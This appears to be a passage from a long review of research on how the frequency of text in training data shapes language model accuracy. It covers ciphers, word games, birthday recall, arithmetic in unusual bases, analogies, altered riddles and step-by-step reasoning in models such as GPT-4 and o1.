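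GPT-4 changed "chanted" to "changed" in "were chanted for security reasons". It also changed "otters" to "others" in a plan to collaborate with otters, "beige" to "big" in "a very beige responsibility", and "monument" to "moment" in "even for a monument". It did not always make such substitutions, and correctly decoded "That's our way of thanking", where "thinking" would have been likelier. But both models produced the original wording more often than the correct answer, whether the researchers scored whole sentences or only the altered words.

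This is better evidence for the frequency explanation than the accuracy figures, because the errors gathered on the one word that the prior makes most likely. If unusual sentences were merely confusing, the errors should have scattered over many wrong words. The test doesn't show that models differ from people, though. McCoy and colleagues didn't give the task to human participants, and a tired proofreader may also read "own" for "owl". The tendency isn't always a defect, either. They mention that McKenzie and colleagues (2023) asked models to repeat sentences containing typing errors and found that the models often corrected them, which most users would want most of the time.

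Other errors introduced words about codes. In rot-2, a rare cipher, besides turning "decision" into "decryption", GPT-4 decoded "a city council worked" as "a code breaker worked" and "The definition of a donor" as "The decryption of a cipher". Again, only the instructions were about codes. "Definition" and "decryption" have the same length, the same first two letters and the same last four, so GPT-4 may have recovered part of the word and filled in the rest from the topic of the prompt.

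These errors do not follow from GPT-2's scores, which measure how likely a sentence is on its own. If a researcher also counts the prompt's effect on probability, they can attribute many more errors to probability after the fact. The one-word test avoids this problem because McCoy and colleagues fixed the expected answer beforehand.

### Unlikely questions

McCoy and colleagues ran the sentence tasks backwards to vary how likely the question was instead of the answer. The models received English sentences and had to encode them in rot-13, reverse them or translate them into Pig Latin. In the acronym task, the seven input words ranged from common to rare while the answer stayed common.

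The probability of the input had much smaller effects than the probability of the output. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the high-probability sentences in rot-13, 10% of the medium ones and 11% of the low ones. Its accuracy on reversal, Pig Latin and acronyms did not depend significantly on how probable the input was. GPT-3.5 was better at acronyms when the input words were common, but encoded almost nothing correctly in rot-13.

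McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would count letters better than emojis, and common words better than rare ones. The results were mixed. GPT-3.5 did better with letters, and GPT-4 did slightly better with common words. But GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, and GPT-3.5 was slightly better with rare words than common ones, which McCoy and colleagues could not explain. With 3,000 lists in each condition, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and only GPT-3.5's advantage with letters was large. These results fit the idea that input probability matters occasionally, but almost any mixture of results would, so the idea is hard to prove wrong, unlike the prediction about outputs.

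Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison between the effects of unlikely inputs and unlikely outputs. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 places twice returns it to where it started. But a model reads gibberish and writes English when decoding, and does the opposite when encoding. On high-probability sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% for decoding and 21% for encoding, and GPT-3.5 scored 21% and 2%. McCoy and colleagues took this as evidence that unlikely outputs hurt performance more than unlikely inputs do.

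Length could also explain the gap. An average sentence takes about 20 tokens in English and 46 in rot-13, so a model that encodes has more than twice as many tokens to get right. If the risk of error were independent for each token and the same for encoding and decoding, a success rate of 51% over 20 tokens would fall to about 20% over 46, which is almost exactly what GPT-4 scored. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 2.5%, and its actual score was 2%.

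Like rot-13, word reversal is its own inverse, but it is a fairer comparison because the sentence has about 20 tokens in either order. GPT-4 restored 97% of the likely sentences to normal order but correctly reversed only 86%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 74% and 46%. So the asymmetry is real, but the rot-13 scores probably exaggerate it.

### Birthdays and arithmetic

Recalling birthdays was the only task in the study where the likelihood of the question greatly affected accuracy. McCoy and colleagues sorted public figures into four groups by how often their names appeared in 3.6 billion words of C4, from at least 2,000 mentions down to between 5 and 19. GPT-4 gave the correct date for 99% of the most-mentioned group and 23% of the least-mentioned. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 9%.

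The researchers matched the groups by birthday, so each person in one group shared a birthday with someone in each of the others. The drop therefore comes from the names, not from famous people having been born on more commonly written dates. GPT-4 gave the right date for the singer Carrie Underwood, but it gave November 16, 1960 for Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on December 14, 1960.

Unlike birthdays, arithmetic has rules, and a model that had learned them should multiply 23 by 18 as reliably as 24 by 18. But Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that models did much better on numerical problems when the numbers in the question were common in the training text.

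GPT-3's developers had looked for this kind of dependence in 2020 and found little sign of it. They searched the training text for exact phrases, such as two numbers joined by a plus sign and followed by an equals sign. They found few matches and argued that GPT-3 could not be getting its sums right mainly by memory. Razeghi and colleagues replied that performance depended on how often even single terms, such as the numbers in a sum, appeared in the training text. They recommended checking a model's results against its training text before crediting it with reasoning.

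The finding suggests that the models had not fully learned the rules, but it does not show that they had memorized the sums. Common numbers are often small or round, so they are easier to calculate with, and they may also produce common answers. As with article swapping, the probability of the question is hard to separate from the probability of the answer.

### Facts that appear only once

The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains a theorem about facts like birthdays. It relates a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in training. The theorem assumes a set of questions whose answers follow no pattern, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. If the training text contains N answered questions, counting repeats, the singleton rate is the number of questions that appear exactly once divided by N.

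The theorem builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised. The share of a sample made up of items that appear only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others must not appear at all. A model asked about one of those missing birthdays can only guess, and it will almost certainly be wrong.

For birthdays, where each person has 364 possible wrong dates, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

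error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely with how often those statements occur in the training distribution. The paper argues that pretraining normally keeps δ small. If N is 100 million and the singleton rate is 20%, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 answered questions, the third term alone is 0.9, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. A companion result gives an algorithm whose error rate is roughly the singleton rate, so the bound can't be improved much when N is large.

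In this theorem every date is equally likely to be correct, so the errors come entirely from lack of exposure and not from a preference for common answers. The theorem therefore applies to GPT-4's birthday results but not to "owl" and "own", where the coded letters contained everything needed for the right answer.

The bound also applies only to models that have not learned to answer "I don't know", which post-training could teach them. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 had not learned this reliably. It was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

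### Rare words in grammatical sentences

Grammar is a better place to look for rules that hold regardless of frequency. Linguists test a language model's grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used collection, has 67 types of these pairs, built mostly from common words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 types at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs of each type per level. The typical noun, verb or adjective in the rarest level is about 160 times less frequent than in the most common level.

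In seven models without post-training, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 4, rare words made sentences far less probable but hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and rarest word levels. The largest drop was Gemma 4 31B's, from 78.6% to 76.0%.

This result is less of a problem for the frequency explanation than it may seem. A prior affects a choice only when it favours one option over the other. Both sentences in each pair contained similarly rare words, so rarity lowered both probabilities and left their order mostly unchanged. It does rule out the cruder view that unfamiliar text makes a model worse at everything.

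The average also hides some large drops in accuracy, including one of 14 points on a type of pair about the passive voice. An example from the rarest level contrasts "Splicers weren't readjusted" with the ungrammatical "Splicers weren't flounced". To choose correctly, a model has to know that "readjust" can take an object and "flounce" cannot, which the form of the verb does not show. Accuracy held steady or improved on pairs that depended on a visible ending, such as a plural "s". Exposure matters when the answer depends on a fact about the particular word. The difference between these kinds of pair resembles the one between birthdays and word reversal.

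People had trouble with the same pairs. White and Arase gave three native speakers 720 pairs, mostly of types on which the models had declined. On those types, the speakers could not decide in 16% of cases at the most common level and 33% at the rarest. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 98% to 88% between those levels. Some of the models' decline therefore reflects confusing sentences. When asked directly whether sentences were grammatical, the models lost 6.7 points on these pairs. They still lost 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended.

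Post-trained models did much better when asked directly. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B chose correctly in only 59% of pairs when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, but in 88% when they asked it a yes-or-no question about each sentence. The probability a chat model assigns to a bare sentence can therefore be a poor guide to what the model is able to judge.

### Ambiguous words

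A frequency prior should show most clearly when there is little evidence. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, using "may" and "must", which each have two main senses. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex is required to be there, or that the speaker infers it, for example from seeing Alex's empty bedroom. In earlier counts of mostly written American English, "must" expressed obligation or something similar 84% of the time, and "may" expressed possibility rather than permission 83% of the time.

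The researchers classified each word's meaning from the models' internal representations, without asking the models what the word meant. They averaged the representations of each word over labelled examples of each sense, then checked which average a new example was closer to. On sentences without surrounding context, this method applied to GPT-2 correctly classified 99% of the possibility uses of "may" and 26% of the permission uses. The figures for "must" were 99% of the obligation uses and 8% of the conclusion uses. Pythia, a larger model with 6.9 billion parameters, showed nearly the same pattern.

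The pattern largely disappeared when a preceding sentence made the sense clear. GPT-2 then scored between 95% and 97% on all four senses, and Pythia between 90% and 100%. The bias toward obligation did not come from the test sentences, because in the set without context, "must" expressed a conclusion (637 cases) more often than an obligation (417).

Results from a third set of sentences, which parents had spoken to young children, fit the frequency explanation less well. Without context, GPT-2 got only 27% of the possibility uses of "may" right, although that sense is more common in general text. The set had just 32 examples of "may", so the low score may be noise. RoBERTa, which reads the words on both sides of a gap, showed little bias on the first two sets, perhaps because a following word such as "be" or "have" often reveals the sense. On the parents' sentences without context, it identified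 every possibility use of "may" but only 72% of the permission uses.

GPT-2 and Pythia are small, old models. Başar and colleagues took the frequencies of the senses of "may" and "must" from published studies. Pythia's training text is public, but no one has labelled these senses in it, and the researchers judged the job too large to attempt.

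## Common and rare versions of the same task

The experiments on unlikely answers and unlikely questions mostly kept the task fixed, but McCoy and colleagues also varied the task itself. They paired a common task with a low-probability task variant, which is about as complex but appears far less often in text. For example, anyone who can sort words from A to Z can also sort them from Z to A, and a programmer would change one setting to reverse the order. A model that had learned the general procedure should be about equally accurate on both versions, while a model that had learned each version separately from examples should be better at the common one.

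To estimate how common each version was, the researchers again used C4 as a stand-in for the training text, along with the Pile, another large public collection. In all seven comparisons they made in 2023, GPT-4 did better on the common version.

### Twenty-five ciphers

Shift ciphers suit this design because there are 25 of them and they all follow one rule. Three shifts are much more common in C4 than the rest. Writers who explain the idea of a cipher often use a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums settled on 13. McCoy and colleagues asked the models to decode the same 100 likely sentences in every cipher. The prompt named the shift and gave an example, so the models did not have to identify the cipher.

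GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and 51% in rot-13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% on rot-2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on rot-13 and zero on every other shift. Difficulty explains this pattern poorly. If decoding means counting back through the alphabet, rot-2 should fall between rot-1 and rot-3, and rot-13 should be harder than any smaller shift. The probability of the answer can't explain the pattern either, because the correct answers were the same for every shift.

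The C4 counts correctly matched the three shifts GPT-4 could handle, but not their order. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, about 60 times as common as rot-2, yet GPT-4 decoded rot-1 and rot-3 better. McCoy and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4 in its mix of documents. Rot-13 appears mostly on forums, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, so the shifts would rank differently in a collection with more explanations and fewer forum posts. This is plausible, but only OpenAI could check it. A model may also learn more from an explanation than from a forum post, because explanations tend to print the plain and coded text side by side. In that case, a simple count would be the wrong measure even if it came from GPT-4's own training text.

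The journal version used rot-12, which is over 100 times less common than rot-13, as its rare cipher. Among the added models, Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, but its accuracy still rose sharply at 13. McCoy and colleagues concluded that Claude 3 had a more general decoding method than the other models. Sensitivity to task frequency is therefore a matter of degree. A model can partly learn the rule and still benefit from practice on one case.

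### Four more pairs

The other comparisons each set one common task against one rare one. These are GPT-4's results from 2023:

| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate English into Pig Latin | Translate English into "Boar Etruscan" | 39% | 13% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
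| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |

McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, which works like Pig Latin but adds "uv" instead of "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmuv" instead of "ainmay". Boar Etruscan words are less likely to appear in text, so the probability of the answer may account for part of the gap in performance between the two. Translating back into English avoids this problem because both versions then have the same answers. GPT-4 still did significantly better with Pig Latin, but the evidence was weaker in this direction, and GPT-3.5's better performance with Pig Latin could have been due to chance.

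Pig Latin also has several real variants, which differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel. The Pile contained 68 mentions that used "way", 46 that used "ay", 26 that used "yay" and 8 that used "hay". GPT-4's accuracy at translating into these variants fell with their frequency, from 42% for the most common to 23% for a rare one. There was no clear trend for translating back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

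The acronym pair has the largest gap, and both versions again had the same correct answers. When asked to combine the second letters of "aplenty maestro precept strayed figment megaton ascetic", GPT-4 wrote PLEEGET instead of PARTIES. Frequency may not fully explain the gap, because picking out a word's second letter without spelling the word out could be harder than picking out its first. GPT-4's near-perfect spelling shows that it had the information, but not that it could retrieve every letter equally easily.

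The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 correctly turned 328 into 622.4 with this formula, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the rare one. The same input gives different answers under the two formulas, so McCoy and colleagues also ran a version with matching answers and different inputs. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the rare one. However, text for international readers often gives a temperature in both units, so GPT-4 may have memorized particular pairs of numbers. The result would then resemble the birthday result more than the cipher result, because exposure to individual facts would explain it even if GPT-4 were no better at applying the common formula.

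For the sorting task, McCoy and colleagues found 95,942 mentions of "alphabetical order" and its equivalents in C4 and 629 of the reverse order, a ratio of about 150. To test whether sorting backwards is simply harder for models, they also had the models sort numbers, because C4 mentions ascending order (21,562 times) and descending order (31,378 times) at similar rates. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending lists and 80% on descending ones. GPT-3.5 scored 66% and 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

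This control is the best evidence in the set that frequency matters, because the gap disappeared along with the difference in frequency. The evidence would be even stronger if both comparisons had used words, because someone could argue that the alphabet is harder to go through backwards than the number line. That may well be true of people too, but they also practise the alphabet in one direction, so frequency may explain that difficulty as well.

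### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 tasks that models did well and created "counterfactual tasks" by changing an assumption that people normally leave unstated, such as the number base in arithmetic or the starting positions of chess pieces. A model with a general method should be able to do these too, if it has understood the new rule.

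To test that understanding, Wu and colleagues gave the models a much simpler question under the same rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 18 is followed by 20, and 27 + 62 makes 100. A model that answers the simple question correctly but gets the sum wrong probably didn't just overlook the instruction to use base 9.

GPT-4 had the following results when the researchers asked it to reason step by step:

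| Base | Next number | Two-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 examples | Four-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 24.0% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 83.4% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 9.1% |

Misunderstanding the base explains little of the drop in accuracy on two-digit sums. GPT-4 correctly named the next number in base 16 every time but still got a quarter of the base-16 sums wrong. Its accuracy was higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that, at least in arithmetic, how common a condition is affects accuracy more than how similar it is to the default.

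The longer sums complicate that reading. On four-digit sums, GPT-4 did worse in base 16 than in base 9, so the more common base no longer had an advantage. Wu and colleagues did not count how often each base appears in text, so their ranking of bases by frequency is an informed guess. They also found that accuracy fell much more slowly with length in base 10 than in the other bases, and attributed this to memorization. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized most of the sums. More practice with adding in base 10 seems a better explanation, and it would also be an effect of frequency.

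The column for 16 examples shows that GPT-4 did much better in every unusual base after seeing worked sums. On the Bayesian account, the examples improve GPT-4's poor estimate of which answer goes with which question. The improvement is also hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4 could only recite base-10 sums.

The programming task compared Python with ThonPy, a language that is identical except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. The item at position 4 of "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. Other languages, including R and MATLAB, also count from 1, so only the combination with Python is rare. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of the Python programs and 24.8% of the ThonPy ones. On the check, which used very short programs, it scored 99.7% for Python and 90.9% for ThonPy.

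The check is less reassuring here because a program may look up many positions. If each lookup had an independent 90.9% chance of success, five lookups would all succeed only 62% of the time. A moderate weakness on the check could therefore produce a large one on the task. GPT-3.5 scored 25.9% on the ThonPy check, so its failure on the full programs is almost no evidence about its programming ability. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate understanding ThonPy from running programs in it.

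Models did worse under the changed rules on most of the tasks, but a rule that seems unusual can still be common in training text. In a task about placing objects on a map, PaLM-2, a Google model, improved from 84% to 95% when the researchers swapped north and south and had it reason step by step in both versions. They suggested that PaLM-2's training data included a lot of plotting code in which the vertical axis runs downwards. McCoy and colleagues regard the counterfactual results as a special case of task frequency, which also covers tasks with no standard version, such as linear functions.

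### The dispute over altered alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, if "abcd" changes to "abce", most people say "ijkl" should change to "ijkm". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these analogies, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training text. They repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet, which they included in the prompt, and GPT-3 did worse.

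One shuffled alphabet began x y l k w b f z and later contained the run q a h v g. Moving the last letter of "qahv" one place along in that order gives "qahg", so "kwbf" should change to "kwbz". A model that used the ordinary alphabet instead would write "kwbg".

In a larger test, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a row of symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people and three OpenAI models. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same in every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, most steeply for symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The difference between people and models shrank on harder problems. When a problem combined three extra complications,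 people solved 26% and GPT-4 20%, and the choice of alphabet made little difference to either.

Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack the robustness of human analogy-making. They argued that a general method should work in any alphabet, unlike one that relies on similarity to the training text.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that the shuffled alphabet tests exact counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new order, and that models count badly. They therefore gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code to look up positions and was about as accurate as people, whereas GPT-4 without code did significantly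 worse. A newly shuffled alphabet gave nearly identical results, so GPT-4's performance did not depend on having seen the published problems.

This reply weakens the claim that GPT-4 could not reason by analogy, but it doesn't establish that counting was the obstacle. The two versions of GPT-4 also had different instructions. The version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, which could have helped by itself. Counting is also an odd explanation for problems about adjacent letters, since finding the letter after "f" only requires reading the list. Lewis and Mitchell tested this directly, and their models could generally name the next and previous letters in an altered alphabet.

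GPT-4's remaining errors offer some support for each side. Even with code, it failed 20 of 60 problems about adjacent letters and 30 of 60 about letters two places apart. On one type of problem, it got nine out of ten wrong after failing to use code to look up the spacing, as the counting explanation predicts. But Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors followed a different rule that fitted the example. For example, someone might see "xklyw" become "xylkw" and swap the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string. People made such errors at a similar rate, and neither counting nor frequency explains them.

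Both sides' results are compatible with the frequency explanation. The ordinary alphabet is so common in text that a model can continue it without working anything out, so it needs a separate procedure only when the order changes. Running code lets the model replace the rare alphabet with something familiar. Once GPT-4 had converted "qahv" to 12, 13, 14, 15, it had an ordinary number sequence to work with. The frequency explanation does not settle the two sides' disagreement about whether a model that needs this help can reason by analogy.

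A second experiment by Lewis and Mitchell gives more evidence about frequency. They used grids of digits with one blank cell, which the solver had to fill in by finding the pattern. The blank was always at the bottom right in the original puzzles. When they moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could point to the blank cell wherever it was, so it had not misread the grid. When they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4 still scored 79%. It therefore had trouble with an unfamiliar form of the task but not with unfamiliar material, which matches McCoy and colleagues' prediction that task frequency would matter more than input probability. A blank at the end also lets a model solve the puzzle by continuing the text, which is what pretraining teaches.

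### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

In the standard river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time, and the solution takes seven crossings. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses a version in which the boat has three separate, secure compartments, so the farmer can take everything at once. Rare versions of a task are usually harder than common ones, but this one is easier, so if a model still gives the seven crossings, the problem's difficulty cannot be the reason.

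*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a set of "unpuzzles", famous puzzles that people changed as little as possible to make the solution trivial. The puzzle writers were instructed to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another change if not. Because this procedure selects puzzles that models get wrong, the set can show that models recite old solutions, but its error rates will exaggerate how often they do.

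Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They did not select puzzles by whether models failed them. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered each riddle ten times with extended reasoning switched off, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

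The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People scored 50.5% and 80.5%. To estimate how well the models had memorized the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original and asked for the rest word for word. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Accuracy on genuine riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles |
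|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that had memorized the most riddles, did worst on the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues also compared riddles, allowing for overall differences between models. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. If a model would otherwise solve an altered riddle half the time, that reduction would lower its success rate to about 43%. The effect is modest, but the frequency explanation predicts it, and a general weakness at riddles would not produce it.

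Recitation is probably not the only cause. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models treated a question with no trick as if it had one. These errors include repeating the old answer and inventing a new trick. A model might invent one because questions worded like riddles nearly always have a trick. Fascendini and colleagues considered the objection that this is sound statistical inference and replied that the models still failed to check what the question required. The two descriptions are compatible, since a strong prior for trick answers is reasonable until the evidence in the question rules them out.

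Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones, even without extended reasoning. A model can therefore have memorized the standard answer and still solve the altered version. The experiment does not show why Gemini differed.

The reversed scores also compare people and models less directly than they appear to. The researchers discarded only 8 of 600 human answers because the person already knew the riddle, so most participants were seeing the riddles for the first time, while the models had read many of them in training. People who know a puzzle well can also reuse a practised method where it no longer fits. A fairer comparison would give the altered riddles to people who had first memorized the originals.

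## Step-by-step reasoning and models trained to reason

Most of the cipher results so far came from models that had to produce the whole decoded message at once. If a model instead works letter by letter and writes each one down, as a person would, each written letter gives it more evidence about the answer, so a frequency prior should matter less. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much influence the prior still has.

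### Three influences on one task

The researchers built seven-letter words by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter token, then sorted them into five bins by how likely GPT-2 rated them. The most likely bin contained words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the least likely contained strings such as "xcbrouw". They encoded 100 words from each bin with each of the 25 shifts and asked GPT-4 to decode them one at a time.

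When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it got nothing right at most shifts. When the prompt demonstrated decoding letter by letter, its average accuracy rose to 32%. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the same problem with sequences of numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that the cipher requires. But the number version also removes the plausible wrong words and the need to move along the alphabet, so it doesn't show which of these caused the errors.

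A model that applied the rule exactly would score 100% at every shift, while one that occasionally slipped would do worse as the number of places to move increased. If each move of one place carried a 1% risk of error, the model would get a seven-letter word right 93% of the time in rot-1, which takes seven moves, and 43% of the time in rot-12, which takes 84. Rot-25 would be as easy as rot-1, because moving one place forward undoes it. Rot-13 needs the most moves, 91, so it should be the hardest, at 40%.

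GPT-4's accuracy did fall from rot-1 to rot-12 and recover towards rot-25, but it jumped at rot-13, the most common shift in text. It was also much higher for likely words. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. To separate the influences, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers, where p is the chance of a correct one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × log P(answer) + b₂ × log P(input) + b₃ × (frequency of the shift in C4) + b₄ × shift + b₅ × min(shift, 26 − shift)

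Each coefficient estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others fixed. Answer probability, shift frequency and both measures of the number of steps had clear effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). The probability of the coded input had no clear effect, but this is a weak test because coded text is always improbable. The evidence for an effect of shift frequency depends heavily on rot-13, because rot-1 and rot-3 are easy as well as common.

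Some of GPT-4's errors look like mistakes in carrying out a real procedure. Undoing rot-20 means moving each letter 20 places back or 6 forward, and GPT-4 sometimes moved letters 6 places back. A preference for common text doesn't predict that error.

GPT-4 needed to write out the letters, much as it needed the written-out equation in the pen-and-pencil puzzle. When the prompt told it to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy dropped to roughly what it had been without reasoning. Telling it to think of each letter before writing the asterisk didn't help. By contrast, putting many errors into the worked example in the prompt made little difference.

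### Answers that depart from the steps

A model can get every step right and still give the wrong answer. If its steps produce the letters S, T, A and Z, the answer that follows is STAZ, but the model may write STAY because STAY is a much more likely word. This regularization introduces an error if the correct word is STAZ, but it corrects one if the correct word is STAY and the model got the last letter wrong in its steps.

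Prabhakar and colleagues counted both outcomes for GPT-4, using 100 words in each row:

| Cipher and words | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, likely words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, unlikely words | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, likely words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, unlikely words | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

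In rot-13, GPT-4 got 70 likely words and 26 unlikely words right, though its steps were right for 16 words in each group. In rot-4, it got 53 likely and 8 unlikely words right, while its steps were right for 26 and 21 respectively. So a word's probability hardly affected the steps, and nearly all of its effect came in the final answer.

The advantage of rot-13 over rot-4 also arose in the final answer. GPT-4's steps were less accurate in rot-13, as the longer shift would suggest, but its answers were more accurate. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorized coded words in rot-13 and could use them to answer directly when its steps went wrong. They also write that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps, but in these counts that is true only for unlikely words in rot-4.

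Changing a decoded answer to a more likely word is often sensible. If the steps spell "marioer", a reader can guess "mariner", but a reader couldn't spot the mistake in a misspelled "xcbrouw". But such changes also led GPT-4 to abandon 14 of its 21 correct rot-4 decodings of unlikely words.

An answer can depart from the written steps for reasons unrelated to word frequency. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of several open models. On a set of school maths problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. This also happened on newly made problems, so memorized solutions can't be the whole explanation. The question, which was still in the input, supplied evidence that the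 corrupted steps lacked. Departing from the steps therefore supports the frequency explanation only if it leads to more likely text, as STAY does.

Such recoveries are rare when nobody tampers with the reasoning, making up at most 1.9% of answers in the same study. An earlier search for silently corrected errors, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), found them only where the test questions had probably been in the training text. This fits the idea of a second route through memory.

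### OpenAI's o1

GPT-4 wrote out steps because a prompt showed it how. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Rewarding correct answers might have weakened habits learned from predicting text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) by repeating part of their earlier work.

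The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance on all four tasks used to test for this effect, which were shift ciphers, Pig Latin, article swapping and word reversal. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 had been without reasoning, but the gap between likely and unlikely sentences was no smaller. The gaps are only roughly comparable because the two studies may have used different sentences.

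Task frequency no longer seemed to affect o1, which did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. It was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from words' first letters and 99.9% accurate at forming them from second letters, which GPT-4 had almost always got wrong.

### Perfect scores and token counts

Scores this high can hide a difference between common and rare versions of a task, a problem called a ceiling effect. Suppose that making a task rarer cuts any model's odds of success to a ninth. A model that scored 90% on the common version would score 50% on the rare one. A model that scored 99.9% would still score 99.1%, which is a drop of about one extra error per 100 examples.

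McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In one, every word in a list began with "i", so o1 had to compare later letters. It sorted these lists much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, it handled rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the sentences were likely, but it did better on rot-13 when they were less likely, as the Bayesian argument predicts.

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which gives another measure of difficulty that can vary even when every answer is right. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. In comparisons between common tasks and rarer variants, it also used far more tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13, and on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, despite nearly equal accuracy. The counts were almost the same for the other three pairs, so task frequency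 had a clear effect on token use in only two of the five.

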